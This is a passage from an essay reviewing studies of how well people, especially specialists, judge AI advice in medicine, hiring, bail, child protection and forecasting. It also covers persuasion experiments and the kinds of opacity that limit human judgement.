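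The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it ($g=0.53$). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI system alone, people working with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI ($g=-0.35$). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and results varied widely between experiments. Still, the new and old sets of studies hardly overlap, so their agreement is reassuring.

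These averages mostly compare different tasks. To test whether knowledge helps people judge the same advice on the same task, researchers have to compare people who know more with people who know less.

### What specialists do with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to win the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

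The first two columns of figures below are the radiologists' results. The last two apply the formula to those results, first for suggestions that are right 70% of the time, as in the experiment, and then for more accurate ones.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, suggestions 70% right | Overall, suggestions 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
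| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

Experience clearly helped when the suggestions were wrong, though even the most experienced readers got more than half of those mammograms wrong. With the high rate of wrong suggestions in the experiment, these readers were about as accurate as the suggestions alone. If the suggestions had been right 95% of the time and the readers had behaved the same way, every group would have been much less accurate than the suggestions, and the advantage of experience would have shrunk from nine or ten percentage points to about four.

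In practice, radiologists would probably accept more suggestions from a better system. Sánchez also points out that these readings had no consequences, and that AI systems in clinical use make far fewer errors. The figures don't show how well the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without a suggestion, so some of those cases may simply have been hard.

Specialists can also fail to notice what an adviser leaves out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the system missed, the readers typically found 71% when working alone and 39% with its prompts. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many errors, but it fits the earlier argument that omissions are harder to see than mistakes.

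Other results are more encouraging for the checklist. In a 2026 trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. The cardiologists who oversaw the system usually caught them, and the cardiologists and system together made fewer errors overall. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it can't include fabrications that all of them missed.

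*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check. There is less evidence on seniority within a specialty. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing AI advice. The benefit did not differ significantly between senior and intermediate-level doctors, but the sample was too small to show that they benefited equally.

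A doctor who recognises bad advice may still not know the right answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors tended to rate a language model's biased answers as neutral or negative, but their own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse after they read those answers. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong (a fairly high $r$ in the formula) but been unable to correct it (a low $q$).

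Doctors may also get little out of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors up to six difficult written cases. A randomly chosen group could consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023, as well as their usual references. According to Sánchez, that group had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. However, the doctors had to decide what to ask GPT-4 rather than judge a fixed list of recommendations, and some may never have obtained its best answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 did modestly improve doctors' performance on patient-care tasks.

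AI assistance has been more reliably useful when doctors search for something visible. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with AI support and 40.4% without it. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a marked spot on an image quickly, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of these trials tested this hypothesis, but it would explain why doctors' knowledge helps them more with some kinds of advice than with others.

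### When experience makes people reject good advice

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters in the early 2020s to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job. He told them to consider only mathematical ability and scored their decisions against the applicants' results in an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters, chosen at random, worked without AI. The rest each used one of three AI systems, which were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and knew how accurate theirs was.

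More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the 75% system, but worse with the 85% system and the perfect one. Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves instead of simply following the advice. In the formula, departing from advice more often raises $r$ but lowers $a$. This improves results when the adviser is weak and worsens them when it is strong, which might explain the recruiters' results.

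The evidence that this is about knowledge is fairly weak. Dell'Acqua classed recruiters as experienced if they agreed that they had considerable experience, and 72% did. This group may have included people who were merely confident. Even recruiters who had hired for years may have learned little about how to tell who is good at mathematics.

On average, recruiters with the 75% system did better than those with the 85% system, though the difference was clear only on a scale that also took their confidence into account. They also spent longer on each application. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking takes effort. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and careful checking always leads to the right decision but takes effort worth 0.1 to her. If advice leaves her 85% sure, she checks, because $1-0.1$ is more than 0.85. If better advice leaves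 her 95% sure, she accepts it without checking and is wrong 5% of the time. She therefore makes worse decisions with the better advice, although she acts sensibly in both cases.

This complicates the arithmetic at the start of the section, because $r$ depends partly on $p$. A person may know enough to notice an error and still miss it because she has good reason to expect none.

Studies that count only how much advice people accept can't show whether experience helps people tell good advice from bad. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, 2024) organised 12 games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and then move at the same time. An adviser suggested moves generated by Cicero, an AI system that plays the game better than people do. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves, and veterans accepted 6.4%.

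These percentages measure how readily players accepted advice, not how well they could tell good advice from bad. The veterans may have recognised bad moves or ignored good ones. Cicero won eight of the 12 games, which suggests that its moves were often worth copying. But Gu and colleagues say that some suggestions conflicted with the alliances players wanted to make, and a veteran would have had good reason to reject those. Novices turned down most of the advice but, with it, performed at about the level of the veterans.

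It can also be right to reject advice often. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges at a first hearing decide whether an arrested person must pay cash bail to be released. A fixed formula turns nine facts about the person's age and criminal record into risk scores, which are used to make a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation.

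Judges' decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendations in 30% of cases when they did not see the recommendations and in 24% when they did, so the recommendations had some influence. But they did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

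Nobody can observe what a person who had to pay bail would have done if released without it, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can't calculate how often each judge was right. The random assignment does let them estimate the difference the recommendations made. Their result supports keeping a knowledgeable person in charge when the adviser is weak, but it provides little evidence about advisers that know more than the judge.

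### Knowing where the adviser goes wrong

A person can know a subject well without knowing which mistakes her adviser tends to make. Knowing those tendencies can help even someone who can't tell whether any particular recommendation is wrong. Consider again the adviser that is right for 96% of patients without kidney disease and 50% of those with it, where one patient in 20 has the disease. A doctor who accepts every recommendation will be right 93.7% of the time. Suppose that on her own she would be right for 80% of the patients with kidney disease. If she ignores the adviser for those patients only, her overall accuracy rises to 95.2%.

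*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) cites an experiment that supports this approach. After a short lesson on how a model's performance can differ between kinds of data, people relied on the model less in cases unlike its training data, where such systems are more likely to fail.

General training in AI may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers inserted serious errors into one group's advice on three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The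 course may therefore have helped, but it did not fully protect the doctors.

Doctors also have trouble discovering an AI system's weaknesses during ordinary work. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily tell how the system performs across a whole hospital. Their medical knowledge doesn't tell them how often the system is right or wrong.

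People also find it hard to use such a count when they have one. In *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents' Advice?* (Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis, 2024), participants played ten games of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. On each turn they proposed a move, saw an AI agent's recommendation and then chose. The agents had received low, medium or high amounts of training. Participants relied too little on the less skilled agents and uncritically on the highly skilled one. With the highly skilled agent, their play improved at first but soon levelled off.

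University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) indicates that people find it hard to apply general knowledge of an adviser to a particular case. In two experiments, 89 participants received advice from seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were more accurate than the participant, some were less accurate, and some expressed too much confidence. Participants improved with advice but gave too much weight to their own opinions. They fell furthest short of the best possible use of the advice when the adviser was very good, even when the researchers told them how good they and the adviser were. A participant might accept that an adviser was usually better than she was and still think that this case was an exception.

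*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured how far people change their minds in response to AI advice. In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI system then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. The 377 participants produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

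People hardly changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a strong belief. They changed them a lot when it contradicted a strong belief, and less than that when they had been unsure. Someone who applied Bayes' theorem with a fixed view of the AI's accuracy would respond differently. If the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups, for example, a verdict of "over 21" should raise a 50% estimate that someone is over 21 to 80%, but a 5% estimate only to about 17%.

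Part of the explanation may be that an estimate of 5% has more room to rise than one of 50%. The habit is bad for a person whose strong beliefs rest on knowledge, since she has most reason to keep those beliefs, but it would make more sense for someone whose strong beliefs are often wrong. The pattern also appeared among the roughly half of participants who received details of the AI system's training, accuracy and rates of each kind of verdict. Kovach and colleagues caution that there is no single correct response for the participants who knew nothing about the system's reliability.

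### Knowing one's own limits

A person choosing between her own answer and the adviser's also needs some idea of how likely hers is to be right. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He and colleagues gave 249 people multiple-choice logical reasoning questions, with advice from an AI system. Participants who overestimated how well they had done relied less on the system, and so missed out on right answers.

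He and colleagues then tried a tutorial that showed people their mistakes and explained them. It made participants much better at estimating their own performance. Those who had overestimated themselves came to rely on the AI more appropriately, although the overall improvement in reliance and accuracy was not statistically significant. But those who had underestimated themselves made significantly worse use of the advice and got more answers wrong. The researchers suspect that learning they were better than they had thought also led these people to believe they were better than the AI.

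For example, suppose a woman gets 60% of such questions right and her adviser gets 70%. If she thinks she gets only 40% right, she will usually accept its answers, which serves her well. If she then learns her true score and has seen the adviser make a few mistakes, she may start to overrule it. Her view of her own ability is now accurate, which gives her less reason to defer, but she still doesn't know how she compares with the adviser. To judge its advice, she needs that comparison more than her own score, ideally for each question.

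Using an AI system can lead people to overestimate how well they are doing. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 Americans 20 reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each problem. They solved 13.0 problems on average, about three more than people in an earlier study who had no AI, but they thought they had solved 16.5.

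Participants at every level overestimated their scores. The lowest-scoring group solved 10.8 problems on average and estimated 15.3, while the highest-scoring group solved 16 and estimated 17.7. People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a course on how AI systems work might make people more sure of their results without making them better at noticing which ones are wrong.

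Participants also guessed that GPT-4o alone would solve about 16.5 of the problems, almost exactly their estimate of their own score with its help. They may have assumed that they would do about as well as the system. If so, a person's confidence in a recommendation she has accepted partly reflects the adviser's reputation, so it gives her little independent warning when the adviser is wrong.

People's knowledge of their own skill can also go out of date. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began to use AI support in colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% during the three months after. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. But if the decline was real, a doctor who judged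 her skill by her old detection rate would have overestimated how well she could check the system's work.

### What a test of the whole checklist would need

None of these experiments tests the full layered checklist, because none measures knowledge, predictive ability and evaluative ability separately in the same people. Most compare people by experience or task performance, either of which may reflect several abilities. The experimenter also usually decides in advance what counts as a good result. For example, the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did not have to consider whether mathematical ability was the right thing to look for.

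A direct test would measure each of the three abilities and then give participants a mix of right and wrong recommendations. If the checklist is correct, participants with all three abilities should be good at telling which recommendations are right, even when the adviser is better at the task than they are. Participants who lack any one ability should do poorly, however strong they are in the other two. The test would also have to measure what participants know about the adviser and about their own accuracy, because someone who relied on that indirect evidence might appear to succeed through knowledge of the subject.

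The bail hearings show why such a test would be hard to run. A judge has to know the facts of the case, predict what the person will do after release, and weigh public safety against the drawbacks of jail. Researchers can check the facts and, for people who are released, the prediction. But two judges who agree on both may still reach different decisions because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and researchers can't determine from court records which judge is right.

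## Whether people can foresee and weigh the consequences

Child protection workers face much the same difficulty as the judges in Dane County. They have to predict what will happen to a child and then decide how much risk justifies intruding on a family.

### What would have happened otherwise

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied an American county where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams investigated about 30% of the reports in the study. For some families, the teams could consult a program that scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years.

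A high score sounds like a good reason to send an investigator, but suppose there are two families and only one investigator. In the first family, the chance that a child comes to serious harm is 40% if nobody visits and 38% if somebody does, perhaps because the agency has already tried everything it can offer. In the second, the chance is 20% without a visit and 8% with one. The first family is at greater risk, but a visit prevents harm in only two such families out of 100. In families like the second it prevents harm in 12. What matters for the decision is the difference

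$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{no visit})-\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{visit}).$$

A risk score doesn't measure this difference. The program was trained on past reports, only some of which had led to an investigation, so its score doesn't cleanly estimate either term.

People judging other kinds of advice need the same comparison. If a chatbot recommends a supplement because 90% of people who take it get over a cold within ten days, the user needs to know what percentage recover that quickly without it.

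As with bail, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same family. Experiments get round this by comparing groups. Their results are a good test of predictive ability because researchers can use them to check forecasts of what difference something will make.

### Specialists against AI forecasters

Some language models already matched specialists at predicting study results in 2024. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 matched 119 experts in forecasting the findings of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) reported that the models predicted results better than human experts.

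In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model and human researchers could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of standard tests. They trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it look up older papers. They also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs in their own specialities, with five people voting on each pair.

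Two studies from 2026 reported less favorable results for AI. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI research. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) put 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology to human experts and 15 language models.

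| Study | What they forecast | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lippert and colleagues | Sizes of effects in one behavioural study | Correlation with results 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two research ideas works better | 48.9% right | 64.4% right |
| *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* | Yes-or-no questions about AI advances | 73.0% right | 52.5% right |
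| Sehwag and colleagues | Results of experiments in natural science | About 20% right | 14% to 26% right |

Wen and colleagues compared their system with experts on only 45 pairs. The system got 29 right and the experts got 22. The human score rises to 27 if only the best expert on each topic, picked by the researchers with hindsight, is counted. The system got 77% right on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which no experts attempted. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small models with special training could match or beat the leading general ones, so people can't judge how well a famous chatbot forecasts from its general ability alone.

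The result in favour of people also has weaknesses. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and the participants answered after many of the advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip any advances they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the outcome.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested much newer models in October 2026 but did not compare them with people. The models predicted how much each of several hundred proposed changes would improve or worsen a machine-learning program. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time but was less accurate about the size of the change. Its predictions and the actual results shared about half their variation ($R^2=0.49$), and it typically predicted a change of 1.2 standard deviations when the real one was 2. Its accuracy also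 varied widely by task, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

### If the adviser forecasts better than its judge

A person who forecasts worse than her adviser seems to have a reason to defer, but how strong a reason depends on whether either of them can tell a good forecast from a bad one. In Sehwag and colleagues' study, the experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on the most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the result.

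Suppose a specialist is right 80% of the time on the fifth of questions she finds most predictable and 5% of the time on the rest, or 20% overall. Her AI adviser is right 25% of the time on both kinds. If she always accepts its forecast, her accuracy rises by five percentage points. If she keeps her own forecast on the predictable fifth and accepts the adviser's on the rest, she is right 36% of the time. This advantage over always accepting its forecast would be smaller if the adviser also did best on the questions she found predictable, and it would disappear if she could not tell which questions those were.

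People can also supply knowledge that the adviser lacks. Sehwag and colleagues found that background knowledge chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, while background that the models wrote for themselves often lowered it. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments and found that giving a model knowledge from past experiments could improve its ranking of new ones more than switching to a different model did. Both results fit the checklist's claim that prediction depends on knowledge. In a hospital or a social work office, the staff may be the only ones with the relevant records.

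A person can still meet the second layer of the checklist when an adviser forecasts better than she does, provided the layer doesn't require her to make every forecast herself. She may be able to say what would probably follow from each option by relying on the adviser's estimates, as a tumour patient relies on her doctor's survival figures. She then judges the recommendation directly, although she judges the forecast only indirectly. She still has to ask for a forecast of each option, including doing nothing, and decide which results are worth forecasting. Otherwise, an adviser might give her excellent survival figures but never mention how long each treatment would keep her off work.

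### Predicting one thing and wanting another

The program in Grimon and Mills's county predicts whether a child will enter foster care, while the workers want to keep children safe. The program's developers chose foster care because it appears in the agency's own records and is a relatively firm sign of serious concern. But whether a child enters foster care is also partly the agency's decision. A child may suffer at home without anybody removing her, and a cautious investigator may remove a child who would have been safe at home.

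Suppose a worker rejects a high score and the child later enters foster care. A researcher who judges the worker's decision by that outcome would count it as underreliance. But the worker may have seen that an investigation would do little for this family, and her reasoning could be right even though the score correctly predicted foster care.

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different standard for such cases, critical use, which is a person's ability to weigh an AI prediction against knowledge she has and the system lacks. In a randomised online experiment to test it, novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with AI predictions. After a quick series of practice cases with nothing at stake, the novices' disagreements with the system came to resemble those of experienced workers. Their written explanations drew on the stories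 in the case files, which were not part of the system's input.

This shows that people can learn fairly quickly to use information from outside the prediction. It doesn't show that they made better decisions, because experienced workers can share the same mistakes. This limitation is hard to avoid in a study that assumes there is no simple answer key. Real workers don't always get this much practice. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a similar tool since 2016, but interviews found that workers had little or no opportunity to learn about it, according to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022).

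Grimon and Mills come closer to measuring the workers' actual goal. In their trial (N = 4,681), they randomized whether a team could see a family's score, then looked at hospital records. Admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the scores. Those teams made better choices about whom to visit, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

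Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers were weighing how much good a visit would do, as well as how much danger the child was in. The teams' notes support this, since teams with the tool seem to have paid more attention to matters it left out, such as recent changes in the family. But nobody asked the workers for separate forecasts, so other explanations could also fit the results. The law also didn't allow a group in which the program decided alone, so the finding that people and the program together would do better than the program alone is based on estimates. Hospital admissions are also a proxy for harm, and miss any harm that never brings a child to hospital.

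The program gave the teams a forecast and left the recommendation to them, which may be part of why it helped. A recommendation already combines a forecast with a view of what matters.

### What a series of recommendations reveals

A user who can't look inside an AI adviser might try to infer its preferences from its recommendations. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) shows mathematically how much she can learn this way. In the paper's model, the user gives the adviser a list of options, and it recommends the one it perceives as highest in its fixed ranking of all options. But it may overlook an option on the list or mistake one for another, and she can't observe this.

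Write $S$ for a list of options, $I(S)$ for the list as the adviser reads it, and $c(S)$ for its recommendation. Kops and Tsakas begin with one assumption about the misreading, which is that a longer list never makes the adviser lose sight of something it saw on a shorter one:

$$S\subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; I(S)\subseteq I(T).$$

Suppose the adviser recommends $y$ from a short list, and then $x$ from a longer list that includes everything on the short one. It must have seen $y$ the first time, so it also saw $y$ the second time and therefore ranks $x$ above it. If the user's conclusions from such cases form a circle, with $x$ above $y$, $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$, no fixed ranking can explain the recommendations. Kops and Tsakas prove that if there is no circle, some ranking combined with some misreading explains them all.

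A person can test whether an AI adviser is consistent. It is harder to test whether the adviser shares her preferences, even if it always recommends what she would have chosen. For example, she might prefer a savings account to a government bond, and a government bond to a company bond, while her adviser mistakes the company bond for the government bond.

| She lists | The adviser reads | It recommends |
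|---|---|---|
| Savings account, government bond | Savings account, government bond | Savings account |
| Savings account, company bond | Savings account, government bond | Savings account |
| Government bond, company bond | Government bond | Government bond |
| All three | Savings account, government bond | Savings account |

An AI adviser could rank company bonds above everything else and still match an investor's own first choice every time, if it misreads company bonds as government bonds. She may well conclude that it shares her preferences. If an update fixed the misreading, the adviser would start recommending company bonds without any change in its preferences. She could expose the misreading by listing only a company bond, since the adviser would then recommend a government bond. But few people would think to ask for a recommendation from a list of one, and the answer still wouldn't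 show her where the adviser ranks company bonds.

Recommendations identify the whole ranking if the adviser also meets a stricter condition, double monotonicity, which means that $I(S)\subseteq I(T)$ exactly when $S\subseteq T$. The bond adviser fails it because it reads "government bond and company bond" as the same list as "government bond". An adviser that meets the condition might still systematically mistake each option for a different one and recommend things that were never on the list. Kops and Tsakas call an adviser's reading grounded if it has no such distortions. Recommendations fit a grounded adviser with a fixed ranking if they pass the usual economic test of rational choice: an adviser that picks $x$ when $y$ is available never picks $y$ when $x$ is available.

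In practice the user would run out of patience, because ten options make 1,023 possible lists. A ranking also leaves out how strongly the adviser prefers one outcome to another, which matters whenever results are uncertain. The user can compare the adviser's ranking with her own only if hers does not change while she asks.

### Advice that changes the standard

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a conversation can move people's opinions. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI system or a human. A control group chatted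 with an AI system about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned bonuses for success. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with control | Extra points for AI |
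|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters because they said more. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' typing speed and message length, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and they were no more persuasive than the debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

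An opinion about a policy combines forecasts with values, and the experiments don't show which of them changed. Someone who is told that a policy would save lives can reasonably come to support it without changing her values. If the claim is true, her new opinion may be better than her old one. But if the method of persuasion works equally well with false claims, being persuaded gives her no reason to think her opinion has improved. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI systems changed people's moral stance, which is closer to a change in the standards people use to judge outcomes. The systems in their experiments were instructed to persuade, and an ordinary adviser may not be.

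A persuasive adviser can change a person's standards until they favour its recommendation. If it talked the tumour patient into minding the side effects half as much, surgery would become the better choice for her, although no fact or forecast had changed. Asking her later whether she was satisfied wouldn't reveal the problem.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. But a decision can have lasting consequences even after the opinion behind it fades. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable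 effect on a new donation, but the charity had already received the first donations.

An adviser's manner can also win approval. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 Americans advice on invented money problems, written in three styles: the neutral analysis of an AI assistant, the principles of a certified financial planner, and the personal experience of an online forum. The facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning stayed the same across the styles. Some participants saw the correct source, some saw none and some saw a false one.

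Participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten questions, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. At the top of that range, a randomly chosen rating of the planner's version would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI version about 63% of the time. Participants thought the planner's version suited the person's situation better, though both versions recommended the same thing. They still preferred the planner's style on eight questions when they saw no source. Labelling the AI version as an expert's raised its ratings for overall quality and for fit with the person's situation by nearly half a standard deviation.

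The effects were modest, and participants were rating advice about a stranger's problem that they didn't have to act on. The planner's version may also have explained the same reasoning more clearly, which would be a fair reason to prefer it. Kapadia and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the advice, so their results can't show how well people tell good advice from bad. The results do show that a high rating for "fits my situation" is weak evidence that the advice fits, because a developer could raise the rating by changing the writing style.

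### Whose values count

People can still reasonably be considered the authorities on their own values. Nobody can prove to a singer that her voice should matter less to her. People also revise what they want after talking to friends and doctors, and are often glad they did. On this view, the standard a person holds after talking to an adviser is still her own, and she is entitled to judge by it.

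The reply is most convincing when someone has a settled preference and will personally bear the consequences of a mistake. A person who has always hated debt can turn down a recommendation to borrow, even if borrowing would make them richer. They can also notice when an adviser is influencing them to think differently, because they remember what they thought before.

A 22-year-old deciding between a well-paid job abroad and one near her parents may have no settled preference, because she has never lived far away and doesn't know how much she would miss them. One adviser might emphasize independence and another family, and each could leave her with a different preference that she sincerely holds. She has authority over her own values, but that doesn't settle which of the two preferences she should act on. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger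 among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). This may be a related weakness, although knowing little about an issue isn't the same as having no settled preference. Most of the shift in their experiments disappeared within months, so a preference she still held long after the conversation would be better evidence of what she wants, but job offers seldom stay open that long.

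The reply hardly applies when the consequences fall on other people. A child protection worker has no special authority to decide how much risk a child should face or how much intrusion a family should accept. She applies a standard that the law and her agency set on their behalf, and she can apply it badly. In Grimon and Mills's trial, workers without the program investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers allowed for underlying risk. Workers with the program investigated Black children with low scores about as often as other children with low scores, and the researchers could not detect any offsetting increase in harm. This finding needs caution because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

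Workers' judgment could also correct the scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that acting on the scores alone would have made investigations of Hispanic and low-income children more disproportionate than the workers' own decisions did. The families could not rely on the worker's sincerity in either case. They would have had grounds to object to a program that persuaded her their privacy mattered less, even if she fully agreed with it.

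## How opacity limits human judgement

A child protection worker who sees that a family has a risk score of 17 out of 20 can't follow the calculation behind it. She may not know which facts about the family raised the score, or whether the program used records she has never read. She may even take 17 to mean that the child is in danger at home, although the program in Grimon and Mills's trial estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care.

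People use the word "opacity" for all four of these gaps, but each one impairs judgement in a different way, and closing one may not close the others.

### Four things that can be hidden

Philosophers often start from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) discusses. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly everything about it that bears on what she can know. The same program can therefore be opaque to a patient but not to an engineer. *Solving the Black Box Problem* adds that many people don't need to know about a system's learned parameters, the numbers it sets during training. *Grounds for trust* (2019) restates the definition in terms of justification, calling a process opaque to anyone who can't access and survey every step that justifies its result.

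The tumour patient whose adviser recommends surgery keeps her three abilities if only the adviser's computation is hidden. She would learn nothing about her tumour, the side effects or how much she would mind them by reading millions of parameters.

The operative reasons are the features of her case that led to the recommendation. For example, the adviser may have recommended surgery because it mistook a smudge on the scan for tumour tissue. She still has her own facts, forecasts and values, but she can't compare them with what the adviser relied on. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that opaque medical AI undermines clinicians' capacity in this way to test its outputs against their own knowledge and experience.

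The adviser may also have evidence that she lacks, such as a genetic test result in her file, and her forecasts are weaker without it. She needs the test result itself, not an account of how the software works. Someone who has the evidence can often judge a recommendation without such an account. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone who reviews the video can see that the person has no weapon, without knowing why the system went wrong.

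Finally, the meaning of the recommendation may be unclear. "High risk" could refer to death within ten years or recurrence within five, with or without treatment. Until the patient finds out which, she can't use any of her abilities to judge the recommendation. Exact numbers can be just as unclear. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that modern image-recognition systems tend to be overconfident, and that nobody can detect this from the output alone. A pathologist looking at one slide can see that a program reports 95% confidence, but not how often it is right when it does.

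| What is hidden | Knowledge | Predictive ability | Evaluative ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computation | Intact | Intact | Intact |
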